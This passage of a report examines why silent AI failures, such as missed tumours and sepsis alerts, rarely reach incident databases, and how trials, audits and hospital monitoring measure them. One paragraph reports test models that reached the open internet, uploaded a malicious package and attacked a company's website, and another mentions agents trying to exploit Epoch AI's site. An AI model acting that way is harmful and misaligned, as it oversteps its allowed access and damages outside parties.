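| AIID | An alleged event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | "Issues": alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected | Human editors |
| AIAAIC | Incidents driven by AI, algorithms or automation, especially those with demonstrable harm | Controversies, especially where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash | Reviewers, using the repository's criteria |
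| OECD monitor | An event in which AI leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | "Hazards": events in which AI could plausibly lead to such harm | Language models |

A silent failure could fit the AIID's definition of an issue, which includes harm that nobody has detected yet. But someone still has to suspect the harm and publish the suspicion.

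### An error also has to become news

A missed tumour can enter a public database without meeting the FDA's definition of a reportable event, so this route avoids one of the four steps described earlier. But it adds two others, because someone has to publish an account and someone has to get it into the database:

expected entries = errors × P(notice) × P(attribute) × P(publish) × P(submit and accept)

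In the first section's invented example of 1,000 missed findings, people notice 50 and trace ten of those to the algorithm. If each of those ten had a 1% chance of becoming public, and half of the published cases entered the database, the database would gain 0.05 entries on average. The FDA would receive 0.3 reports on average, six times as many. One newspaper investigation could expose dozens of misses at once, but journalists would need a reason to investigate.

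*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports the view of Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of those to the database. Atherton calls all the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". Even a full count of those experiences would omit silent failures, because a patient with an undiscovered tumour isn't yet experiencing a harm they could connect to AI.

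What enters a database also depends on what its editors choose to research. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added from May to July 2026, about 15 of them on Kosovo. Reports of fake videos around an election there had prompted Atherton to search older local coverage. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harms occur.

The OECD's monitor covers far more news, but the hazards it records are often warnings rather than events. On 1 December 2026 these included a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. A hospital's discovery that its software had become less accurate would also fit the definition of a hazard. But the monitor finds hazards only through the news, and journalists are more likely to cover a speculative warning about the world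 economy than a routine audit in a radiology department.

The OECD calls the monitor a tracker of "media discourse" and acknowledges that it probably contains only a subset of incidents. According to the monitor's home page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the share is measured against news about AI rather than use of AI. It would fall if newspapers published twice as many articles about AI investment, even if systems failed as often as before.

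### Which wrong outputs become public

Only two of the 148 titles in Atherton's list (1.4%) concern harm related to a patient's care. One describes a stroke during a 2023 sinus operation that allegedly involved TruDi, the navigation system in the Reuters investigation. In the other, ChatGPT allegedly discouraged a Florida pastor from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Both patients became seriously ill. No title in the list describes imaging software that missed a finding.

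Three months of entries can't establish the share for the whole database, especially when editors' interests affect which entries are included. But two is very few compared with the number of reports the FDA receives. Reuters found at least 1,401 about AI-enabled devices over nearly five years, an average of more than 70 every three months. The public database therefore adds few cases involving regulated medical devices to those in MAUDE, although MAUDE isn't designed to collect cases like the chatbot one.

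False negatives do sometimes enter the database. One of the 148 entries concerns Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the earthquake that struck Turkey in February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The algorithm in the opening case also failed to raise an alarm, but everyone could tell within minutes that the earthquake warning was missing, while a missed tumour may stay hidden for years and then affect one patient at a time.

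In facial recognition, false matches are much easier to discover than missed ones. Two of the entries describe people in Maryland and Florida whom police allegedly arrested because of a wrong match. An innocent person who is arrested knows that something has gone wrong. When the software fails to match a photograph of the actual offender, the police have no lead, and nobody has a reason to complain about the software.

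Errors in legal documents are an exception, because they resemble silent failures but often become public. Judging by their titles, 11 of the 148 entries concern invented citations, false quotations or other AI errors in court documents. A lawyer who files an invented precedent has accepted a plausible wrong answer, much as a radiologist accepts a false all-clear. But opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check each citation and can do so in minutes, and court filings are usually public. In radiology, no opponent benefits from proving that a scan wasn't clear, and the scan is confidential.

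A wrong output can therefore become public even if it injures no one, provided someone independent checks it with little effort and publishes the result. Hospitals could do the checking, but most patients' scans are confidential, so any published findings would have to protect patient confidentiality.

The mix of entries has also moved away from accidental errors. The AI Incident Database (AIID) labelled 72 of an early set of 100 classified entries as accidents and only four as deliberate or expected. In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify AIID entries, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025.

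That share could fall without any drop in wrong outputs, because entries about generated media have multiplied. The classifications are also uncertain. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers to test whether the models could classify incidents as consistently as people.

### Near misses and failures without a known victim

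An entry does not require visible harm. In the early set of 100, 41 entries described harm, 15 described a near miss and 44 were unclear. Near misses were a larger share of these entries than of the MAUDE reports, where they were 11 of 266. But these near misses had already become public, so they don't show how well the database captures ordinary errors that someone caught.

Some errors that are caught before they cause harm are hard to classify under current rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines near harm as a chain of events that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but it usually doesn't count if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked.

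A radiologist who catches a tumour the software missed could be either kind of safeguard. The radiologist is independent of the software, like the worker who cuts the power. But Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include human operators and an organisation's workflows, and a hospital may rely on the radiologist's check as part of its process. The table applies their rules to several versions of the opening case.

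| What happens after the software misses a tumour | Probable treatment in the AIID |
|---|---|
| The radiologist notices the tumour and reports it | Near harm or an ordinary product error, depending on whether the radiologist counts as part of the system |
| The radiologist accepts the all-clear, and the patient later sues | Incident |
| The radiologist accepts the all-clear, and nobody ever finds the tumour | No entry |
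| An audit finds that the software's sensitivity has fallen, but not which patients it affected | Issue |
| The software misses tumours only in a laboratory test | Issue or no entry |

The database's editors created the "issue" category because so many submissions didn't describe a specific event, as the definition of an incident requires. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that within two years of the database's public launch, it had a backlog of submissions that didn't qualify as incidents but still contained useful information about possible harm.

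The AI Incident Database can include an incident without a named victim. When editors can't identify the individuals harmed, they can name a group, such as women job applicants. The database includes Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which allegedly showed gender bias in its rankings of job applicants. The database's *Enterprise AI systems* lists 34 reports about the tool. This case is closer to a biased diagnostic algorithm than to a car crash, because the alleged problem was a pattern across many outputs.

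Harm that appears only in aggregate is harder to capture. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents, found that some harms are spread across thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". In one example, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to users who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but the database's editors included the case because of the possible harm to society.

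Atherton and McGregor's 2026 rules appear stricter. If a source reports only a statistical disparity, without identifiable events, editors should treat it as an issue until they can identify the underlying incidents. If a detector's sensitivity has fallen, identifying them may be impossible, because nobody can tell the additional misses from the expected ones.

Editors decide whether AI is implicated in an incident by asking if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The Nottingham mammography experiment suggests that when radiologists overlook a cancer that software has missed, almost half the time they would have overlooked it without the software too. An editor looking at one patient's scan usually couldn't tell whether the software had made a difference.

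Paeth and colleagues also warn that some facts are impossible to recover, for example when a system didn't record enough about its inputs and outputs. They point out that compulsory reporting wouldn't remove this uncertainty.

### What developers can find in their own data

An AI developer can sometimes discover failures that no outsider has reported. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models a real connection. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

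Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. Without being told, even a company that noticed the attack on its website might not have guessed that it came from a safety test. Anthropic could trace the attack to the test because it had a record of what each model did.

Behaviour this rare would be hard to find in a small sample. If ten of the 481 million transcripts contained it, a random sample of one million would have about a 2% chance of including any of them. An automated search can cover every transcript, but someone must first decide what to look for, and the search may still miss it.

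A medical software company could not find missed tumours in the same way, because its logs don't contain patients' later diagnoses.

A company that runs a chatbot could similarly search for users who show signs of a mental health crisis, but this would measure something different from complaints to a regulator. Suppose the search found 10,000 such users in a week, and regulators received 20 complaints that the chatbot had caused a crisis. Many of the other 9,980 users would have been unwell before they opened the chatbot, some may have got useful help from it, and the search would have flagged others by mistake, so they would not all be unreported victims. The search would also miss people whose messages gave no sign of distress.

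A person who complains believes that the product did harm, whereas the search counts cases of a condition among users, whatever the cause. To find out how often the chatbot makes people worse, researchers would need to know what happened to similar people who didn't use it. The search can still identify conversations in which the company should check whether the chatbot responded safely.

Developers have a strong reason not to publish what they find. McGregor (2026) had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own incident collections, but writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this hasn't happened as expected. McGregor attributes this to the risk that a company's honest account of how its product caused harm will be used against it in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000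 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome.

According to McGregor, many companies collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which they don't label as harm. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn internal incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make the company's product safer, but competitors and regulators would learn little if the original accounts stayed private.

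Organisations sometimes publish problems even when no harm is visible. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that AI agents had tried to exploit its website during another firm's safety tests, and the AIID recorded this as an incident. Another new entry concerns Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, which told patients about unauthorised use of their health information in a radiology research study. The hospital had no indication that anyone had misused the information. The case involved no visible injury to a patient, but the entry records a privacy problem rather than a misread scan.

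### The value of a record of known failures

Supporters can answer that these databases were never meant to count every failure. McGregor compares the AIID to aviation's records of past accidents, which help engineers avoid repeating them. McGregor argues that without a shared record, every product team "starts from zero".

A single entry can be enough for this purpose. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter too. The AIID added both cases months later, too late to prevent the second crash. But a third company could now use the entries to test its robots on glass, even without knowing how often such crashes happen.

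Researchers can also look for patterns across entries, as CSET did when it used the database's reports to identify six ways in which AI deployment leads to harm. Old events can enter the record when they become public. One of the wrongful arrests that the AIID added in 2026 happened in 2021, so a cancer that someone traces to an algorithm after five years could still be added.

However, entries often lack the detail engineers need. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts these databases with aviation, where investigators can establish what went wrong. It cites critics who say that media reports contain too little information for developers to avoid the same mistakes. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. If a newspaper reports that "an AI system" missed a cancer, another hospital can't tell whether it uses the same product.

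The databases could record more medical failures if their editors looked for them. Atherton's work on Kosovo shows that one editor can recover events that international news has largely ignored. The AIID's rules also favour primary documents such as regulators' notices and recall reports, so an editor could search the FDA's recalls and add the device that its manufacturer recalled for low sensitivity, at least as an issue. Editors could also add audits and research findings as issues, or as incidents if they identified specific cases of harm.

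## Does active measurement find what reports miss?

Sepsis is hard to recognise early, so many hospitals use software to score each patient's risk. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. According to Healthcare Innovation (2021), the model had no independent test until researchers at the University of Michigan compared its scores with their own patients' outcomes.

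*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

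The model sent alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the cases it identified were in patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors seldom learned anything useful from its alerts.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the figures from Epic, the developer, were so much better. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a definition of little clinical value.

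Reports do not seem to have been the first sign of the problem. Sánchez notes that clinicians had not detected the model's poor calibration in routine use. They must have noticed false alarms, because about seven in eight alerts were for patients without sepsis. But a missed case produced no alert, and a doctor who diagnosed sepsis had little reason to look up the patient's earlier scores.

Results from one hospital don't necessarily apply to another. Outside tests of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The lowest is slightly worse than guessing, and the highest matches Epic's best figure.

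Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same patients in four health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

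The new version also needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to send an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

Even in this large study, Wong and colleagues could not count every miss, because they identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated would be missing from both the hospital's incident reports and the audit.

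### Errors that appear when researchers compare groups

In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated high cost as a sign of great need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

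The algorithm could predict costs well and still be unfair, so a check of its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity because they compared the scores with separate measures of illness. No complaint seems to have prompted the audit. A patient who was passed over would not have known about the score, and a doctor who thought one score too low could not have seen the pattern by race.

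Pulse oximeters have a similar problem, although they are physical devices. An oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, while a blood test measures it more accurately. Sjoding and colleagues compared the two in 2020 for patients whose oximeter reading was a reassuring 92% to 96%. At their hospital in Michigan, the blood test showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

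Hospitals had both readings, and therefore the ground truth, in their records for years before researchers used them to compare the groups on this scale. A nurse who saw one wrong reading could reasonably have blamed a cold finger or a loose clip. It is unclear whether anyone had reported the disparity to the FDA, but laboratory researchers published evidence of a similar error in dark-skinned volunteers in 2005. Hospitals continued to rely on the readings after that study.

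### How the MASAI trial counted missed cancers

Measurement can also show that an algorithm has not increased misses, which a lack of reports cannot do. The best example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Its main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round is due.

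The trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI or by two radiologists without it. In the AI group, the software sent each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates come from Sánchez.

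| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

For the AI group, sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept the AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. They narrowly ruled that out, but the result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference too small for any individual radiologist to have noticed among more than 100,000 women.

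The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have harmed the patient. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so the comparison favours the AI even if it prevented no interval cancers.

Some tumours grow after the scan, so an interval cancer isn't always a missed cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists who re-examined the original images of 119 interval cancers in Switzerland saw possible signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the other 69%. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a review of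 46 cases, in which radiologists classified 17% as clear misses and 41% as truly negative, with faint or ambiguous signs in the rest. Reviewers who know that a woman later had cancer may also see signs that nobody could fairly have expected the first reader to notice.

Random assignment removes much of this uncertainty. Fast-growing tumours should be about equally common in both groups, so a large difference in interval cancers would probably come from how the scans were read. A hospital that only counts interval cancers before and after buying an algorithm doesn't have that protection.

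The MASAI trial took nearly five years, from the first enrolment in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026. By then researchers had compared version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers the share was about 45% with both versions. An audit that included only cancers found at screening would have suggested a clear improvement, although the new version was no better at recognising the cancers that screening had missed.

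### Measuring an algorithm in ordinary use

Few hospitals can run a trial of 100,000 people. A cheaper method is the random check suggested earlier for chest X-rays, in which radiologists reread some of the scans the algorithm cleared. They don't see the algorithm's output or the first report. If they disagree with the original result, an expert panel or a further test settles the question.

If a hospital rereads one in ten of 9,000 cleared scans and finds two missed tumours, its best estimate is 20 misses in total. But with so few cases, the true number could plausibly be from about two to 72.

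A second reader can also miss the same tumour. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data in which screening detected about 70% of breast cancers even though two radiologists read each mammogram. A sample of second readings would therefore underestimate how many tumours the algorithm misses unless the hospital also followed the patients over time.

Following patients means linking the scans to later diagnoses, including those made at other hospitals:

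1. The hospital lists every patient the algorithm cleared, with the date and software version.
2. It waits for a fixed period, such as two years.
3. It matches the list against a cancer registry that collects diagnoses from many hospitals.
4. Radiologists reread the original scans of patients who developed cancer, mixed with scans of patients who didn't, so that they can't tell which are which.
5. The hospital calculates how many visible tumours the algorithm missed and compares the result with earlier periods or versions.

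This method can find a false all-clear that the radiologist accepted, even if nobody suspected the algorithm. But it depends on a registry that covers enough patients, and many don't. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of ways to study medical devices, lists incomplete coverage, poor links between registries and substantial running costs as common problems.

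A hospital can get a faster warning by monitoring the algorithm's inputs and outputs. While the algorithm is known to work well, the hospital records baseline data such as patients' ages, the scanner model and the share of scans flagged. It then compares each new week or month with that baseline. If the share of flagged scans suddenly halves, staff can investigate before any later diagnoses arrive.

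An alarm of this kind isn't evidence of an error, since the algorithm might flag fewer scans when a hospital starts screening healthier people. It could also flag the usual number while missing more tumours and flagging more scans without them. *SMART*, a proposed template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example that combines both kinds of check. Every three months, staff review the model's calibration and its AUC in different groups of patients. They have to validate the model again if the disease's prevalence changes by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. A change in prevalence may be harmless. A fall in the AUC shows that the model is performing worse, but staff need the patients' diagnoses to calculate it.

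### When successful treatment looks like an error

Even complete follow-up can give the wrong answer if doctors act on an algorithm's predictions. In an earlier example, software warned that 100 patients would develop sepsis. Without treatment, 40 would have, but doctors treated all 100 and prevented 30 cases. The table adds 900 patients who received no warning, 20 of whom developed sepsis.

| | If nobody had acted on the warnings | What the records show |
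|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among 100 patients with a warning | 40 | 10 |
| Sepsis among 900 patients without one | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 33% |
| Share of warnings that appear correct | 40% | 10% |

The model appears to miss two-thirds of cases when it actually misses one-third. It appears worse the more illness it prevents. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that such results could lead a hospital to abandon a useful model. A tumour detector has less of this problem because a biopsy can still confirm the tumour it found.

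One remedy is to withhold a model's warnings for a random group of patients and see what happens to them. That would give an accurate answer, but Ansari and colleagues see an ethical problem once doctors rely on the model, because the patients without warnings may get worse care.

They propose estimating the number of prevented cases instead. The estimate depends on how much more often doctors treat patients since the model arrived and how much the treatment reduces the risk. In simplified form, the corrected sensitivity is

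1 − cases without a warning ÷ (recorded cases + prevented cases)

In the example, this is 1 − 20 ÷ (30 + 30), or 67%, which is correct. If the hospital estimated that treatment had prevented only 15 cases, it would calculate 56%. An accurate estimate requires the hospital to account for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and nobody can fully test whether it has done so. Ansari and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulations, and it currently works only for models that make a single yes-or-no prediction for each patient.

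### Language models as judges

Much of the cost of measurement is experts' time, so the FDA is paying for research into whether AI can do some of the checking. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a contract that Cognita, part of the Radiology Partners group, announced in September 2026. The company has 18 months from June 2026 to build a "jury" of language models that grade radiology reports written by people and by AI.

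The jury will evaluate reports on about a million examinations, whereas studies with human readers typically cover a few hundred cases. The larger sample could reveal problems with uncommon diseases or particular makes of scanner. Several models grade each report so that the result doesn't depend on one model's biases. Radiologists then review the most serious disagreements and decide whether the report was wrong, the jury was wrong or the case was ambiguous.

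A jury of models is less useful if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models overlooks 20% of errors. If their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook the same error 0.8% of the time, but if they always overlooked the same errors, all three would still miss 20%. Radiologists who reviewed only disagreements would never see the errors that all three models missed. They could find some of them by also checking a random sample of the reports that the jury unanimously approved.

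The jury also needs something reliable to compare an AI report with. Cognita's earlier evaluation method compares AI-generated text with a radiologist's report, so it can't find a tumour that both the AI and the radiologist missed. To catch that mistake, the jury would need the patient's later diagnosis or another independent reading of the scan.

### Monitoring in US hospitals

The FDA has also begun to build a system for collecting performance data from hospitals. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), the non-profit that runs the confidential reporting network described earlier, announced a contract with the agency to monitor AI-enabled devices in real-world use. Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data and ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to 康's Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (2026). A public website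 will display the results. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, according to Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026), so useful results are probably more than a year away.

The contract addresses the lack of independent data, but participating hospitals will use only some of the more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices the FDA has now authorised. A rarely used device may also produce too few cases to reveal a fall in accuracy. In the earlier example, detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% took about 8,600 scans for one device with one fault. A dashboard that showed only how often staff used a device or how many scans it flagged would be much easier to produce, but it wouldn't measure errors.

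In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how to monitor devices that use it after sale, but the paper creates no duty to monitor them. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already lets the agency order some manufacturers to collect data on a device after sale. But Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, notes that the agency describes this authority as limited and lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. The institute favours concentrating on devices whose outputs have already raised objective concerns. That would cost less than monitoring every device, but it would leave out those that have given no reason for concern.

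### Which hospitals can measure

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they already check them. In a 2024 survey published by ONC, the federal office for health information technology, 82% of these hospitals had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 79% monitored or re-evaluated them after introduction. Only 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias.

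These figures probably overstate how much useful measurement takes place. About half of the invited hospitals did not respond, and hospitals could count any monitoring, however basic. An earlier study described by Healthcare Dive asked more specifically about tests with a hospital's own data, and found that 61% had tested for accuracy this way and 44% for bias. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

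Small, rural and independent hospitals are less likely to test models locally. They may lack the data analysts to do it, and because they have fewer patients, even a well-staffed team would need longer to collect enough cases. The differences between hospitals in the sepsis studies show that measurement by large hospitals can't fully replace local tests. If ECRI's participants are mostly large hospitals with spare staff, its results will be least informative about smaller hospitals, which most need outside help.

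Small hospitals could reduce the gap by sending their algorithm's outputs and patients' later diagnoses to a shared service that analysed the results for each site. They would still need staff to gather the diagnoses, but they wouldn't each need a statistician.

### From accuracy to patients' health

An accurate algorithm doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Doctors might ignore it, or it might find disease for which earlier treatment makes no difference. Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on the 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and counted how many had evidence of each kind.

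| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital | 3 | 0.2% |

The search covered one trial register and one database of medical papers, so it probably missed some studies, particularly any that used a different product name. But it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall result. The other 1,354 devices aren't necessarily ineffective, and some may not need a trial of their own. An algorithm that only shortens a scan, for example, could reasonably be judged on image quality.

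The lack of outcome evidence limits what monitoring a tumour detector can achieve. A hospital can confirm that sensitivity is still the 90% stated on the label without knowing whether the algorithm has ever helped a patient live longer. Even the MASAI trial measured missed cancers rather than deaths.

### Where measurement still depends on reports

Measurement often shows that an algorithm performs worse in one place without showing why. Wong and colleagues found a likely reason the new sepsis model's performance differed between hospitals. The model can't make reliable predictions during a patient's first hour in hospital without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can get one. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude them. A nurse in the emergency department could immediately identify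 slow blood tests as the cause of a fall in performance that an analyst might take weeks to explain.

Someone also has to decide which comparisons to make. The hospitals in the oximeter study already had the necessary readings, but the disparity became visible only when researchers separated the readings by race. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, also mentions skin colour as a factor that can affect how medical technology performs. An analyst can easily compare results by age, sex and race, but is unlikely to think of every scanner setting or local habit that might matter. ECRI has started to receive reports about AI through its network, which could help analysts choose comparisons for the new monitoring system.

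Suppose a hospital does 2% of its scans on a mobile scanner, and a technician reports that the lung algorithm hardly ever marks anything on them. A random audit large enough to include 86 tumours would contain only about two from that scanner, too few to test the technician's suspicion. After the report, the hospital could look up every patient with lung cancer who had been scanned on the mobile scanner and check whether the algorithm had found the tumour.
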